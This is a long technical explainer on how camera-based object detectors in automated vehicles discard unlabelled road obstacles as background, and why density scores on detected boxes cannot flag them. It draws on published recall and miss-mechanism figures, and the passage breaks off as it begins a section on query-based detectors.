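# Unknown road objects that a detector treats as background, and why density scores on detected boxes miss them

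## How a detector turns a camera frame into boxes

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes. Each box is a rectangle around something in the image, with a class name such as "car" and a confidence between 0 and 1. In an automated vehicle, the detector runs on camera frames as they arrive, and the path-planning software uses the boxes to work out what is on the road. Engineers choose a fixed set of classes, usually a small one, before training. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) trained a driving detector on laser scans instead of camera images, with three classes: car, pedestrian and cyclist.

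Suppose a mattress lies in the lane ahead. The detector has no class for mattresses, and it can fail in two ways. It may draw a box around the mattress and label it a car, or it may draw no box there, so its list of boxes looks the same as it would for an empty lane. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) treats both failures as safety-critical.

The wrong label is the more familiar failure. The detector that Huang and colleagues trained labelled a bike rack as a pedestrian with confidence 0.86 and a signboard as a pedestrian with 0.74. A vehicle that acts on such a box may brake hard when no pedestrian is there. In *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) show a detector with 20 classes, none of them "elephant", that labelled elephants in a picture as "cow" with confidence 0.96 and "horse" with 0.93. Labelling the mattress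 as a car might do little harm, since a vehicle ought to stop for a stationary car too. A later component can also check a mislabelled box, but it has nothing to check if the detector treats the object as background and outputs no box.

### Known classes, unknown objects and background

A known class is a category that engineers trained the detector to find. An unknown object is a physical object whose category had no label in training. Many papers call objects of known classes in-distribution (ID) and unknown objects out-of-distribution (OOD). The mattress is unknown even if a few mattresses appeared in the training images, as long as nobody drew boxes around them.

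Background is everything the detector is trained not to report, which includes more than the sky, asphalt and walls the word suggests. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) give the example of a detector for people and dogs, for which trees, fences and frisbees are all background. The mattress is background too. In image classification, an input is out-of-distribution when it belongs to none of the training classes. Huang and colleagues point out that by this definition no object could be out-of-distribution for a detector, because its known classes and background together cover every object. They therefore define the term relative to the known classes alone.

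Researchers count an object as found when a detected box overlaps the object's true box closely enough. They measure the overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. The usual threshold for a match is 0.5, which is the IoU of two boxes of the same size and shape when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width. An ignored object is an unknown object that no detected box matches at this threshold. Under this definition, a mattress with a well-fitting box marked "car" is not ignored. But a mattress whose only box is a large one that also covers half the crash barrier counts as ignored, although the vehicle would get some warning of it.

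### From pixels to proposals

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced a detector that is a good example to study because it carries out in separate steps what newer designs combine. Researchers who study unknown objects also still experiment on it, although the real-time detectors most common in industry now belong to another family, YOLO.

The detector begins with its backbone, a convolutional network that engineers usually take from an image classifier. The backbone turns the image into a feature map, a coarse grid in which each cell holds a long list of numbers, called features, that describe the patch of image around it. With ResNet-50, a common backbone, the last grid has one cell for every 32 pixels in each direction and 2,048 numbers in each cell, so an image of 640 by 480 pixels becomes a grid of 20 by 15. Many detectors add a feature pyramid, which supplies grids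 at several resolutions so that small objects are not lost inside a single cell. Every later part of the detector uses these features. As Miller and colleagues point out, the backbone itself does not locate or classify anything. At this point the mattress has features like everything else in the frame, and the detector has not yet selected or rejected it.

Next, a small network called the region proposal network picks out regions that may contain an object. It starts from anchors, which are template boxes of several sizes and shapes centred on each cell of the grid. A typical image has roughly 20,000. For each anchor, the network computes an objectness score and a correction to the position of the edges. Many neighbouring anchors cover the same thing, so the network drops any candidate that overlaps a higher-scoring one with an IoU above 0.7. It then passes on the 300 highest-scoring candidates,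 called proposals, though this number is adjustable and the version that Miller and colleagues ran keeps 1,000. Both settings discard most of the candidates, so the classifier never processes those regions.

"Objectness" has two meanings. In the general sense, it is a score for how likely a region is to contain any object, whatever its class. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) aims for this kind of score, which has to separate both known and unknown objects from the background. The objectness score in Faster R-CNN has a narrower training target. Ren and colleagues define it as membership in the set of known classes versus background, so the mattress is not guaranteed a high score.

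An unknown object may still get a box. YOLO detectors also compute an objectness score, which their designers describe as the probability that a known object is present. Dhamija and colleagues found that the score was also high for many unknown objects, and they suggest interpreting it as a measure of generic objectness instead.

### From proposals to boxes

The second stage of Faster R-CNN is almost the same as that of its predecessor, *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015). For each proposal, the detector takes the part of the feature map inside it and condenses it to a fixed size, for instance 7 by 7 cells, whatever the proposal's shape. A few more layers turn the result into a single feature vector, from which the detector computes two outputs.

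One output, the classifier, gives K + 1 probabilities that sum to 1, one for each of the K known classes and one for a catch-all class called "background". The other output gives four numbers for each known class, which shift and stretch the proposal to fit the object tightly. The background class has no such numbers because background regions have no true box for the detector to learn from.

In an invented example with the three classes from before, the proposal on the mattress might score 0.08 for car, 0.03 for pedestrian, 0.01 for cyclist and 0.88 for background. A patch of bare asphalt could get the same four scores. The classifier has no output for "an object, but of some other kind", so it doesn't pass on whatever information in the features distinguished the mattress from the road surface.

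Next, the detector applies a confidence threshold. It outputs a box for a known class only if the probability of that class reaches a minimum. It compares each known class with the threshold separately instead of taking the largest of the K + 1 probabilities because, as Dhamija and colleagues explain, the background probability can exceed that of the correct class even on objects of known classes. The background probability affects the result only because all the probabilities sum to one, so a higher background probability leaves less for the known classes. With a threshold of 0.3, the value that Miller and colleagues used, the detector outputs no box for the mattress above. With a threshold of 0.05, it would label the mattress a car with very low confidence.

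According to Montoya and colleagues, engineers usually choose the threshold that gives the best accuracy on test images of the known classes, and discard everything below it. Unknown objects play no part in that choice. Setting the threshold near zero isn't safe either, because a vehicle that brakes for objects that aren't there is also dangerous. *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection* (Zhao, Lv and colleagues, 2023) shows that a badly chosen threshold lets through many false boxes or removes real ones.

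Several of the remaining boxes usually cover the same object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes these near-copies. Within each class, it keeps the most confident box, discards every other box that overlaps it by more than a set IoU (often 0.5), and repeats this with the next most confident box that remains. The boxes left at the end are the detector's output, and only these count as detected boxes. Images in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs for training and testing detectors, contain about seven labelled objects on average. To get from 20,000 anchors to a list of that length, the detector has to discard nearly all of them. It is right to discard nearly all of these, but it also discards the anchors on the mattress along with those on the asphalt.

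### Detectors without a proposal stage

One-stage detectors skip the proposal network and classify every candidate location directly. RetinaNet, presented in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017), scores about 100,000 locations per image. It gives each known class an independent score and has no background output, so a location counts as background when every score is low. Some YOLO versions multiply the class scores by objectness, so a region is kept only if both are high enough. YOLO26, described in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), has two output modes. The default returns at most 300 detections without NMS, while the optional one makes 8,400 predictions and uses NMS to remove duplicates.

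Query-based detectors also work without anchors. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, in which a transformer fills a fixed number of slots called object queries. Each slot gets either a box and a known class or the label "no object", which the paper says plays much the same role as background. RT-DETR, the faster variant from Zhao and colleagues, starts its queries from the 300 best-scoring positions in the image features, which is close to a proposal step. All of these detector designs have to discard most of their candidates, though at different stages, and none of the standard versions has an output for an object of unknown kind.

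### A check that starts from a box

Detectors often give unknown objects a known class, and a common check for this mistake is the density score. It measures how typical a detected box's internal features are of the known classes by comparing them with features from ordinary cars, pedestrians and other known objects. A box with untypical features probably holds something else, even when the classifier's confidence is high. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) reports a case in which the detector labelled a giraffe as a horse with confidence 0.96. The paper's score for that box was 0.002, which means that about 99.8% of the comparison boxes from known classes looked more typical. A real horse scored 0.92.

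Such a check might well flag a "car" in the vehicle's lane whose features are wrong for a car. But Montoya and colleagues point out that scores of this kind take the detector's predictions as input, so they also miss any object the detector didn't predict. The mattress that never received a box gets no score, so it triggers no alarm.

Some researchers have deliberately left such cases out. Huang and colleagues exclude background objects that the detector does not report, arguing that they "do not affect the performance of the object detector and other downstream tasks". That is reasonable for a bush at the roadside but hard to accept for a mattress in the lane, because path planning is a downstream task, and a planner that relies on the boxes would treat the lane as clear. We therefore need to know how a detector comes to discard a solid object in plain view, how often it does so, and whether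 anything can recover the object.

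## Why training turns unlabelled objects into background

A detector learns from images in which annotators have tried to draw a box around every object of the known classes. A loss function measures the errors in the detector's predictions, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss. Annotators do not mark the background, so the training code treats everything outside the boxes as background, including objects that the annotators were not asked to label.

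### One training step with a car and a cone

A street image might show a car and, some metres away, a traffic cone. Only the car has a labelled box, because "cone" is not a known class.

In Faster R-CNN, the training code first assigns targets to anchors using the rule of Ren and colleagues. An anchor is positive (target 1) if its IoU with a labelled box is above 0.7, or if it has the highest IoU of any anchor with that box. Any other anchor is negative (target 0) if its IoU with every labelled box is below 0.3. The rest are not used in training. Only the car has a labelled box. An anchor that fits the cone perfectly has an IoU of 0 with that box, so it is negative.

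The code then draws 256 anchors at random from the image. At most half may be positive, and negatives fill the gap when positives run short, so in an image with one labelled car most of the 256 are negative. For each one, the loss compares the objectness score p with the target p*:

L = −[p* ln p + (1 − p*) ln(1 − p)]

The classification loss for a positive anchor is −ln p, which is small when p is close to 1. For a negative anchor it is −ln(1 − p), which is small when p is close to 0. The full loss averages these values and adds a term for the position of the box. This term includes only positive anchors, so the network is not trained to fit boxes to cones.

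Here is the calculation with invented scores from a half-trained network:

| Anchor on | IoU with the car | Target p* | Objectness p | Loss | Slope (p − p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the car | 0.80 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 | −0.10 |
| part of the car | 0.50 | none | 0.70 | none | none |
| the cone | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.92 | +0.60 |
| bare asphalt | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | +0.05 |

The slope is the rate at which the loss changes with the raw score from which the network computes p. A training step moves the raw score in the direction opposite to the slope's sign, so it raises the car's score and lowers the cone's. The cone's slope is twelve times the asphalt's because the network had partly recognised the cone as an object, which is penalised as a large error when the cone has no label. If the cone had been labelled, its slope would have been −0.40 and the same step would have raised its score.

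In any one step the random draw usually misses a given anchor on the cone. But training passes over the images many times and cones are common in street scenes, so anchors on cones still get drawn often. *Self-supervised Robust Object Detectors from Partially Labelled Datasets* (2020) explains that YOLO computes its objectness loss over all anchors instead of a random sample, so an unlabelled object that the network has located correctly still gets a target of zero. RetinaNet's focal loss strengthens the effect. It shrinks the loss of any prediction that is already nearly right, so that easy background does not dominate training. With its usual setting and the scores above, the cone's loss rises from 18 to about 2,600 times the asphalt's.

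The second stage of Faster R-CNN, the classifier, has its own rule for choosing training examples. In the original version, Girshick took 64 proposals from each image. A quarter of them had an IoU of at least 0.5 with a labelled box, and the rest, used as background examples, had a best IoU between 0.1 and 0.5. A cone standing alone on the road has an IoU of 0 with the car, so this classifier never trains on it. A cone in front of the car that takes up a fifth of the car's box has an IoU of 0.2, so it can be a background example. Implementations that drop the lower limit train on both.

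The classifier's loss is −ln p_u, where p_u is the probability it assigns to the target class. Suppose it assigns the cone probabilities of 0.30 for car, 0.20 for pedestrian, 0.05 for cyclist and 0.45 for background. The target is background, so the loss is −ln 0.45, or 0.80. The training step then lowers the scores of all three known classes and raises the background score.

### Objects that a detector finds and then loses

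Yang, Liang and Carin (2020) observed this effect during training and reported it in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem*. They randomly removed 10% of the boxes from PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 labelled classes. They then trained Faster R-CNN and checked whether it detected each object just before and just after training on that object's image. After training on an image, the detector was more likely to detect the labelled objects in it and less likely to detect the unlabelled ones. In one image where only a sofa had a label, the detector repeatedly found two monitors and a chair, then missed them immediately after training on that image.

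The detection rate for the unlabelled objects nevertheless rose over the first five passes through the data, because the detector kept relearning monitors and chairs from other images where they were labelled. Cones are not labelled in any image, so only a resemblance to known classes could bring their scores back up. The experiment therefore probably understates the lasting effect on unknown objects.

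Yang and colleagues also found that, for the same total number of labelled boxes, a smaller set of fully labelled images gave a better detector than a larger set with gaps. This suggests that missing labels themselves harm training. Their method treats unlabelled regions as a mixture of background and missed objects, and subtracts an estimate of the penalty that the missed objects would add. On 50 classes of the OpenImages collection, it raised average precision, the usual accuracy measure for detectors, from 33.6 to 36.6. But the estimate comes from the labelled objects, so it suits a missed chair in a dataset with other labelled chairs better than a cone in a dataset where only cars are labelled.

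The problem can return when engineers add a class. Shangguan and Rostami (2024), in *Improved Region Proposal Network for Enhanced Few-Shot Object Detection*, describe cows that count as background in older images, where nobody labelled them, and as objects in newer ones. A team that adds "cone" to its list would have to label the cones in its old street scenes or train on contradictory targets.

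Ordinary accuracy figures give little indication that a detector has learned to treat unlabelled objects as background. *Large-Scale Object Discovery and Detector Adaptation from Unlabeled Video* (2017) reports an experiment with street scenes in which objects of unrecognised kinds could serve as negatives. The paper concludes that this "conceptually sounds dangerous" but introduces few errors in practice. Those errors concern known categories such as cars and pedestrians, and a detector can miss every cone while still finding cars as well as before.

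### Explicit and implicit bias

The detector can also ignore a mattress in the lane, even if no mattress appeared in the training images. This is a different effect from ignoring the cone, which was present in those images.

Explicit bias, a term from *Self-Trained Proposal Networks for the Open World* (Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2022), arises when the loss treats an unlabelled object, such as the cone, as a negative. Implicit bias, as used here, affects the mattress. The network has learned what objects look like from cars, pedestrians and cyclists, so if the mattress resembles none of them, it may score low even though no training step pushed its score down. Changing how the loss treats unlabelled regions can help with the cone, but detecting the mattress requires the network to learn a broader idea of what an object is.

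An experiment by Inkawhich and colleagues helps separate the two. They trained two detectors, Faster R-CNN and OLN, on different subsets of the 80 COCO classes and measured how many objects of the remaining classes each found. OLN learns objectness by predicting how well a box fits, without using negatives, so it avoids the explicit bias. The figures are average recall in per cent, which is stricter than recall at an IoU of 0.5 because it also averages over higher thresholds.

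| Training classes | Faster R-CNN, 100 boxes | OLN, 100 boxes | Faster R-CNN, 1,000 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 COCO classes | 36.0 | 44.8 | 51.4 |
| 20 VOC classes | 25.1 | 33.2 | 42.4 |
| 5 VOC classes | 20.7 | 26.9 | 38.1 |
| animals only | 13.5 | 16.4 | 31.3 |

OLN's recall falls by almost two thirds as the training classes become fewer, and its lead over Faster R-CNN shrinks from 8.8 points to 2.9. Explicit bias alone would not explain this drop, because OLN avoids the negatives. Avoiding them helps, but with a narrow set of classes most of the shortfall remains. The comparison is imperfect because the unseen classes change from row to row and the number of training images also falls.

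Another remedy addresses the source of explicit bias. *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* (2021) notes that many objects lack labels even in COCO, which is densely annotated. Its method crops a patch of background small enough that it is unlikely to contain another object, enlarges it, and pastes the labelled objects onto it. In tests by Inkawhich and colleagues, this detector reached 30.8 with the 20 VOC classes, against 25.1 for Faster R-CNN. The difference roughly indicates how much unlabelled objects in the background lower the score.

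In 2020, Dhamija and colleagues gave the first formal account of detection with unknown objects, which makes a related distinction. They separate "known unknowns", such as grass and trees, which a detector can learn to reject because they appear in training, from "unknown unknowns", which first appear when the detector is in use. They also group detector designs by how each handles regions with no known object. Early detectors such as OverFeat had no background class, and their probabilities for the known classes had to sum to 1, so they assigned a known class to every window. Researchers abandoned this design because it produced many false detections. Later detectors can reject a region through a background class, as in Faster R-CNN, through low scores for every known class, as in RetinaNet, or through an objectness score, as in YOLO.

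Dhamija and colleagues argue that none of these designs solves the problem, because no dataset can contain every kind of object a detector should reject. They worried that detectors would assign unseen objects to a known class with high confidence, as theirs did when it labelled elephants as cows. Such errors are compatible with implicit bias, because training does not determine the score of an object it never covered. A detector may therefore miss a mattress even though it boxes an elephant that looks enough like a cow.

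### Does a detector with many classes escape the problem?

The best evidence against a strong explicit bias comes from *Detecting Twenty-thousand Classes using Image-level Supervision* (Zhou, Girdhar and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the detector Detic. The paper compares two proposal networks trained on LVIS, a collection of about 100,000 photographs with labels for 1,203 classes. The first was trained with all the labels and the second without those of the 337 rarest classes, so objects of those classes counted as background in its training. With 1,000 proposals per image, the second network still covered 78.5% of these objects at an IoU of 0.5, against 79.7% for the first. With 100 proposals, the figures were 62.2% and 63.3%.

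This result appears to conflict with the cone example. But a rare class in LVIS has labels in at most ten images, so removing those labels takes away very few positive examples, and the two networks would probably have scored alike in any case. The same paper reports a stricter test, in which each proposal network was trained on one half of the classes and tested on the other half. In one direction, recall was 69.6%, against 82.2% for a network trained on the classes it was tested on. In the other direction, it was 62.9% against 80.8%. Leaving the tested classes unlabelled therefore lowered recall by 13 to 18 points.

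That is still impressive generalisation, and Zhou and colleagues credit the diverse vocabulary, because a proposal network trained on hundreds of kinds of object learns something close to a general concept of an object. They also started from a backbone trained to classify images into about 21,000 categories, so its features had probably already captured many of the supposedly new objects. They allowed 1,000 proposals per image, which is generous for images with fewer than 20 objects, and the classifier may still reject any of those proposals.

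A driving detector has far fewer classes. BDD-100K, a large collection of driving images, has ten, covering eight kinds of vehicle and road user plus traffic lights and traffic signs. The table above suggests that Detic's result would not fully hold for such a detector, since average recall at 1,000 boxes fell from 51.4 with 40 varied classes to 31.3 with animals alone.

More driving footage would not necessarily make up for having few labelled classes. When Inkawhich and colleagues kept all 20 VOC classes but only a tenth of the labels, about 49,000 boxes, Faster R-CNN's recall at 100 boxes was 20.5. With five classes and about 357,000 boxes, it was 20.7. Cutting the classes from 20 to five therefore lowered recall about as much as removing nine tenths of the labels. A driving dataset can have millions of boxes that cover little besides vehicles and people.

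None of these experiments used street scenes, so we can only guess how large the drop would be for a driving detector. It would probably still find some unlabelled objects, since even the network trained only on animals found a fair share of furniture, vehicles and kitchenware. Explicit bias may also be worse on the road than in LVIS, because cones, barriers and bins often appear unlabelled.

### When suppression is the aim

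Many researchers want a detector to ignore unknown objects. Dhamija and colleagues describe them as objects that the detector "needs to reject", and by that standard a detector succeeds when it draws no box around an elephant. This view makes practical sense if the detector's only job is to find known classes, and false boxes can cause needless braking.

Wu, He and colleagues (2025) use explicit bias for this purpose in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*. The paper extends the group's conference paper on "hallucinations" in YOLO detectors, their word for known-class boxes on objects of other kinds. They collected about 2,000 photographs of things that resemble the known classes but don't belong to them. A language model suggested the categories, and the researchers checked them by hand and removed images that contained known objects. They then trained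 a finished YOLOv10 detector for 20 more passes over its original data plus these photographs, deliberately treating everything in the new photographs as background, just as ordinary training treats the unlabelled cone.

The test used a detector trained on BDD-100K and about 2,000 images with no objects of its known classes. The method reduced the number of boxes on these images from 1,367 to 218 and lowered accuracy on known classes by about one percentage point. It also worked on Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR. The method can target a single kind of mistake, such as detecting horses as pedestrians. With 100 photographs of horses, it reduced the number of false pedestrian detections in a test set of horse images from over 1,000 to roughly 300.

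What happens to the horse? Wu and colleagues count every box on these images as an error and call zero the ideal, so they do not measure whether the detector can still find the objects. Their figures do allow an estimate. They also ran a filter that compares each box's features with the most similar features from known classes, which is a kind of density score, and marks untypical boxes as unknown. Subtracting the boxes that kept a known class from the total gives the number that the filter marked:

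| Boxes on the test images | Original detector | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| All boxes | 1,367 | 218 |
| Still given a known class after the filter | 734 | 127 |
| Marked unknown by the filter | 633 | 91 |

The number of wrong labels fell by more than four fifths, and so did the number of warnings about unknown objects. Losing some of these boxes did no harm, because part of the test set consists of scenes without any recognisable object. But when the detector no longer puts a false "pedestrian" box on a horse, the vehicle doesn't slow down for it and the filter can't mark it as unknown.

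In the Faster R-CNN version, Wu and colleagues added a rule that discards a proposal whenever background is its most probable class. On BDD-100K, this raised the share of correct boxes from 61% to 76% but cut the share of known objects found from 72% to 64%. Most of the boxes it removed were false, but a few contained real objects that were small, partly hidden or badly lit. During the extra training, they froze the backbone and changed only the proposal network and the classifier. The backbone therefore computes the same features for a horse as before, but the later stages now reject them.

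## Where an unknown object is lost inside the detector

A detector can drop the mattress at several points between the anchors and the final list of boxes, and its output looks the same in every case. Anyone who wants to recover the mattress needs to know where it was dropped, because a region discarded late has already passed through most of the network, while an early discard leaves little information about the object.

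Miller and colleagues told these cases apart by recording a detector's intermediate results and assigning every labelled object it missed to one of five "false negative mechanisms". All their objects belong to known classes, so the results don't apply directly to an unknown object such as a mattress.

### Five ways to miss an object

Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian, which it should have found. First, the proposal stage may have output no box that overlaps the pedestrian with an IoU of at least 0.5. In Faster R-CNN, this happens when none of the corrected anchors overlaps the pedestrian enough, or when those that do have objectness scores too low to be among the 1,000 proposals passed to the next stage.

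A regressor failure occurs one step later. A proposal fits the pedestrian, but the second stage's correction to the edges moves the box away.

The classifier causes the other three mechanisms. In interclass classification, a box fits the pedestrian, but only a wrong known class, such as cyclist, reaches the confidence threshold. In background classification, a box fits, but no known class reaches the threshold. In classifier calibration, the detector produces a well-fitting box marked "pedestrian", but non-maximum suppression removes it in favour of a worse-fitting "pedestrian" box with higher confidence. The better box would have survived if confidence had tracked the quality of the fit.

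To assign a missed object to a mechanism, Miller and colleagues work backwards from the end of the pipeline:

1. Compare the object with every box as it stands after the regressor's correction. If none reaches an IoU of 0.5, go to step 4.
2. Among the boxes that fit, look for one with a score of at least 0.3 for the correct class. If there is one, the mechanism is classifier calibration.
3. Otherwise, look for a score of at least 0.3 for any other known class. If there is one, the mechanism is interclass classification, and if not, background classification.
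4. Check the proposals as they were before the correction. If one of them fitted the object, the mechanism is the regressor, and if none did, the proposal process.

Each object is counted at the furthest stage that any of its boxes reached. If 40 boxes fit a pedestrian, and the classifier rejects 39 as background and scores one as a cyclist, the pedestrian is counted under interclass classification.

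### How often each mechanism occurs

Miller and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet on two collections of internet photographs. One was COCO and the other was ExDark, which has 7,363 pictures taken in low light. They trained both detectors on COCO. The last five columns divide up the missed objects:

| Images | Detector | Objects missed | Proposal process | Regressor | Interclass | Background | Calibration |
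|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | 28.8% | 20.0% | 2.5% | 12.2% | 58.2% | 7.1% |
| COCO | RetinaNet | 32.7% | 5.9% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| ExDark | Faster R-CNN | 28.4% | 7.1% | 2.3% | 23.0% | 54.0% | 13.6% |
| ExDark | RetinaNet | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.4% | 66.9% | 12.7% |

(For Faster R-CNN on COCO, the paper also gives a miss rate of 30.0%, which changes nothing below.)

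Background classification is the largest cause of missed objects in every row of the table. Faster R-CNN missed about 6% of all labelled COCO objects because it proposed no box that fit them, and about 17% because the classifier classified every fitting box as background. Using a larger backbone barely changed these proportions.

Pictures taken by robots gave quite different results. In one set, a person turned a book, bottle or cup in front of a humanoid robot so that the camera captured it from odd angles. Faster R-CNN missed 37.5% of these objects and RetinaNet 48.5%, mostly through interclass classification, which works out to about 56% and 64% of their misses. The other set came from robots searching tunnels and caves for objects such as backpacks, helmets and fire extinguishers. The detectors, trained on about 28,000 of the team's own images, missed only about 17% of these objects,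 but background classification caused 82.8% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 94.6% of RetinaNet's. Results from COCO are therefore a poor guide to how a detector will fail on a particular vehicle.

Engineers also cannot tell from the detector's output how an object was lost. Miller and colleagues compared their categories with those of TIDE, an earlier tool that sorts errors using only the final boxes. About half of all misses fell into TIDE's "missed" category, which mixed objects that had no proposal with objects that the classifier rejected. Most of the errors that TIDE labels as poor localisation came from the classifier.

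### The mattress in the pipeline

An unknown object such as the mattress has no correct class, so the classifier calibration mechanism cannot occur as defined. Interclass classification now means that the detector outputs a box marked "car", which a density score can examine. Background classification is no longer a classifier error, because training rewarded the classifier for labelling unlabelled objects as background.

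The same training probably makes failures of the proposal process and the regressor more common too.

Here are two invented cases, the same mattress close to the vehicle and far away:

| Step (invented numbers) | Mattress at 25 m | Mattress at 70 m |
|---|---|---|
| IoU of its best corrected anchor | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Objectness of that anchor | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Rank among all candidates | 412 | 2,350 |
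| Among the 1,000 proposals? | yes | no |
| IoU after the second correction | 0.74 | none |
| Scores for car, pedestrian, cyclist | 0.08, 0.03, 0.01 | none |
| Score for background | 0.88 | none |
| What removes it | confidence threshold of 0.3 | limit of 1,000 proposals |
| Mechanism | background classification | proposal process |

At 25 metres, the detector had a good box on the mattress until the second-to-last filter removed it. At 70 metres, an anchor also fitted the mattress, but its objectness was too low for it to reach the classifier. Where the mattress is lost depends partly on how many proposals the detector keeps. The nearer mattress ranked 412th, so the original Faster R-CNN's limit of 300 proposals would have removed it before classification too.

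Non-maximum suppression can still remove an unknown object, which is a variant of the calibration failure. Suppose the box around the nearer mattress scores 0.35 for car, enough to pass the threshold. A looser box that includes part of the crash barrier scores 0.50 for car and overlaps the first box with an IoU of 0.55. The detector keeps the looser box and deletes the tighter one. If the looser box has an IoU of only 0.45 with the mattress itself, the mattress becomes an ignored object.

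### Rejected objects and objects never proposed

The remedies depend on the difference between the two columns. For the mattress at 25 metres, the detector computed a box, an objectness score, a feature vector and a full set of class scores, then discarded them. Another program can read these values first and judge them by a different standard. For the mattress at 70 metres, there is no box feature vector to judge. The backbone's feature map still covers that patch of road, but nothing marks it as a region to examine. *Tunable Hybrid Proposal Networks for the Open World* (2022) concludes that the recall of the proposal network limits any open-set detector built on it.

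Miller and colleagues suggest using the first case as an alarm, because high objectness without any output box may indicate a missed object. They add that the proposal network had worked correctly in every case of background classification. This is close to true by definition, since an object is only counted in this category if a box fits it, and it doesn't help with the objects that lacked a proposal.

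There is decent evidence that the discarded values contain useful information. *Beyond Known Objects* compared the distributions of scores from an unmodified Deformable DETR, a faster-training relative of DETR, for known objects, unknown objects and background. It measured the distance between two distributions as the average amount by which scores must shift to turn one into the other. For class confidence, background was 0.530 away from known objects but only 0.126 away from unknown ones, so a confidence threshold that removes background also removes most unknown objects. A simple measure of how strongly the final features respond increased the distance between background and unknown objects to 0.195. The separation is still modest, and the measure also responded to small fragments and image edges, but the features had kept some information that the class scores had lost.

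*Opening up Open World Tracking* (Liu, Zulfikar and colleagues, 2021) measured how many unknown objects get a proposal in a relative of Faster R-CNN trained on the 80 COCO classes. With 1,000 boxes allowed per image and non-maximum suppression switched off, the boxes covered 95.4% of known objects and 75.5% of unknown ones at an IoU of 0.5. Coverage of unknown objects dropped from 98.2% for large ones to 85.9% for medium ones and 66.1% for small ones, while coverage of small known objects was still 91.4%.

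"Small" here means less than 3% of the image. If that refers to area, the limit in a 1,280 by 720 frame is a square about 166 pixels on a side. With an assumed focal length of 1,000 pixels, an obstacle 1.5 metres wide would exceed this size only within about 9 metres, too late to stop at ordinary town speeds. The figure for small objects is therefore the relevant one for braking, and a third of them get no box even under generous settings.

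Road images give a much worse figure. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *CODA*, collected 1,500 driving scenes with 5,937 unusual objects that could obstruct a vehicle, over 90% of them from classes outside the usual lists. They measured how many of these objects the proposals of Faster R-CNN matched and how many its final boxes matched, whatever the class label:

| Training data | Proposals | Final boxes |
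|---|---|---|
| SODA10M | 16.2% | 13.0% |
| BDD-100K | 20.0% | 19.2% |
| Waymo | 13.7% | 12.4% |

By these numbers, at least four fifths of the objects had no fitting proposal, and the later steps removed few of the rest. That is nearly the reverse of what Miller and colleagues found for known classes, but the contrast may be smaller than it looks. The paper does not specify whether the first column counts all 1,000 proposals or only the 100 highest-ranked, the usual limit for this measure. With the lower limit, an object whose first fitting proposal ranked 412th would count as never proposed, even though the classifier processed it.

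How Li and colleagues selected the objects also matters. For about three quarters of them, they first ran another detector and discarded candidates it had already boxed, so the collection leans towards objects that detectors miss. Subtracting this part from the totals suggests that about 30% of the unfiltered quarter had a fitting proposal, whether the training data was SODA10M or BDD-100K. That is less extreme, but still far below the 75.5% from general video. A driving detector probably never proposes a large share of unusual obstacles, though the exact share is uncertain.

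### One-stage detectors lose objects later

RetinaNet has no proposal network that could discard the mattress early. It classifies 163,206 anchor boxes for a 640 by 480 pixel image, compared with 1,000 proposals in Faster R-CNN. Few objects lack a candidate box, and those that did on COCO were probably smaller than the smallest anchors. Almost every unknown object is therefore recoverable, with features and class scores that a program could read.

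On COCO, RetinaNet did not miss fewer known objects than Faster R-CNN. It lost only about 2% of all known objects because they had no candidate, against 6% for Faster R-CNN, but it lost about 25% to background classification, against 17%. RetinaNet's classifier has to reject all the background itself, while Faster R-CNN divides that work between two stages. The mattress is also harder to recover, because its few good candidates are among more than a hundred thousand others, nearly all of which really are road, sky or wall.

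Studies disagree on whether RetinaNet or Faster R-CNN does better with unfamiliar objects. In *CODA*, RetinaNet matched 25.2% of the unusual objects when trained on SODA10M, almost twice the 13.0% of Faster R-CNN. But *What leads to generalization of object proposals?* (2020) found that RetinaNet fell behind Faster R-CNN by more on unseen classes than on seen ones, with a drop of 3.5% on the unseen classes. The paper attributes this to RetinaNet's focal loss, which turns unlabelled objects into especially strong negative examples.

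The disagreement may be partly due to how many boxes each detector outputs. In the *CODA* test, RetinaNet produced an average of 86 boxes per image, while Cascade R-CNN, an improved version of Faster R-CNN, produced 21. When Li and colleagues counted only the best ten boxes per image, the two detectors had nearly the same score on the stricter average recall, at 5.4% and 5.5%. RetinaNet's advantage therefore came mostly from outputting more boxes, and a vehicle's planner may not be able to use the extra ones.

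A one-stage detector can also use two confidence thresholds to separate background, unknown objects and known classes. *Identifying Out-of-Distribution Samples in Real-Time for Safety-Critical 2D Object Detection* (Blei, Jourdan and Gählert, 2022) does this with YOLOX, a YOLO variant, for drones that must avoid other aircraft. The detector treats a prediction as background if its highest class score is below the lower threshold, as a known class if the score is above the upper threshold, and as an unknown object if the score is in between. The paper counts unknown objects that fall below the lower threshold separately from those given a known class, so its results show how many are lost as background.

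### Query-based detectors can lose objects at either end

Miller and colleagues left transformer-based detectors to future work. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, have since traced unknown objects through a detector that is fairly similar to those. It starts from random boxes instead of anchors and refines them in six stages, with a query feature vector for each box. The known classes were the 20 PASCAL VOC classes, and the test images contained 15,704 objects of other COCO classes.

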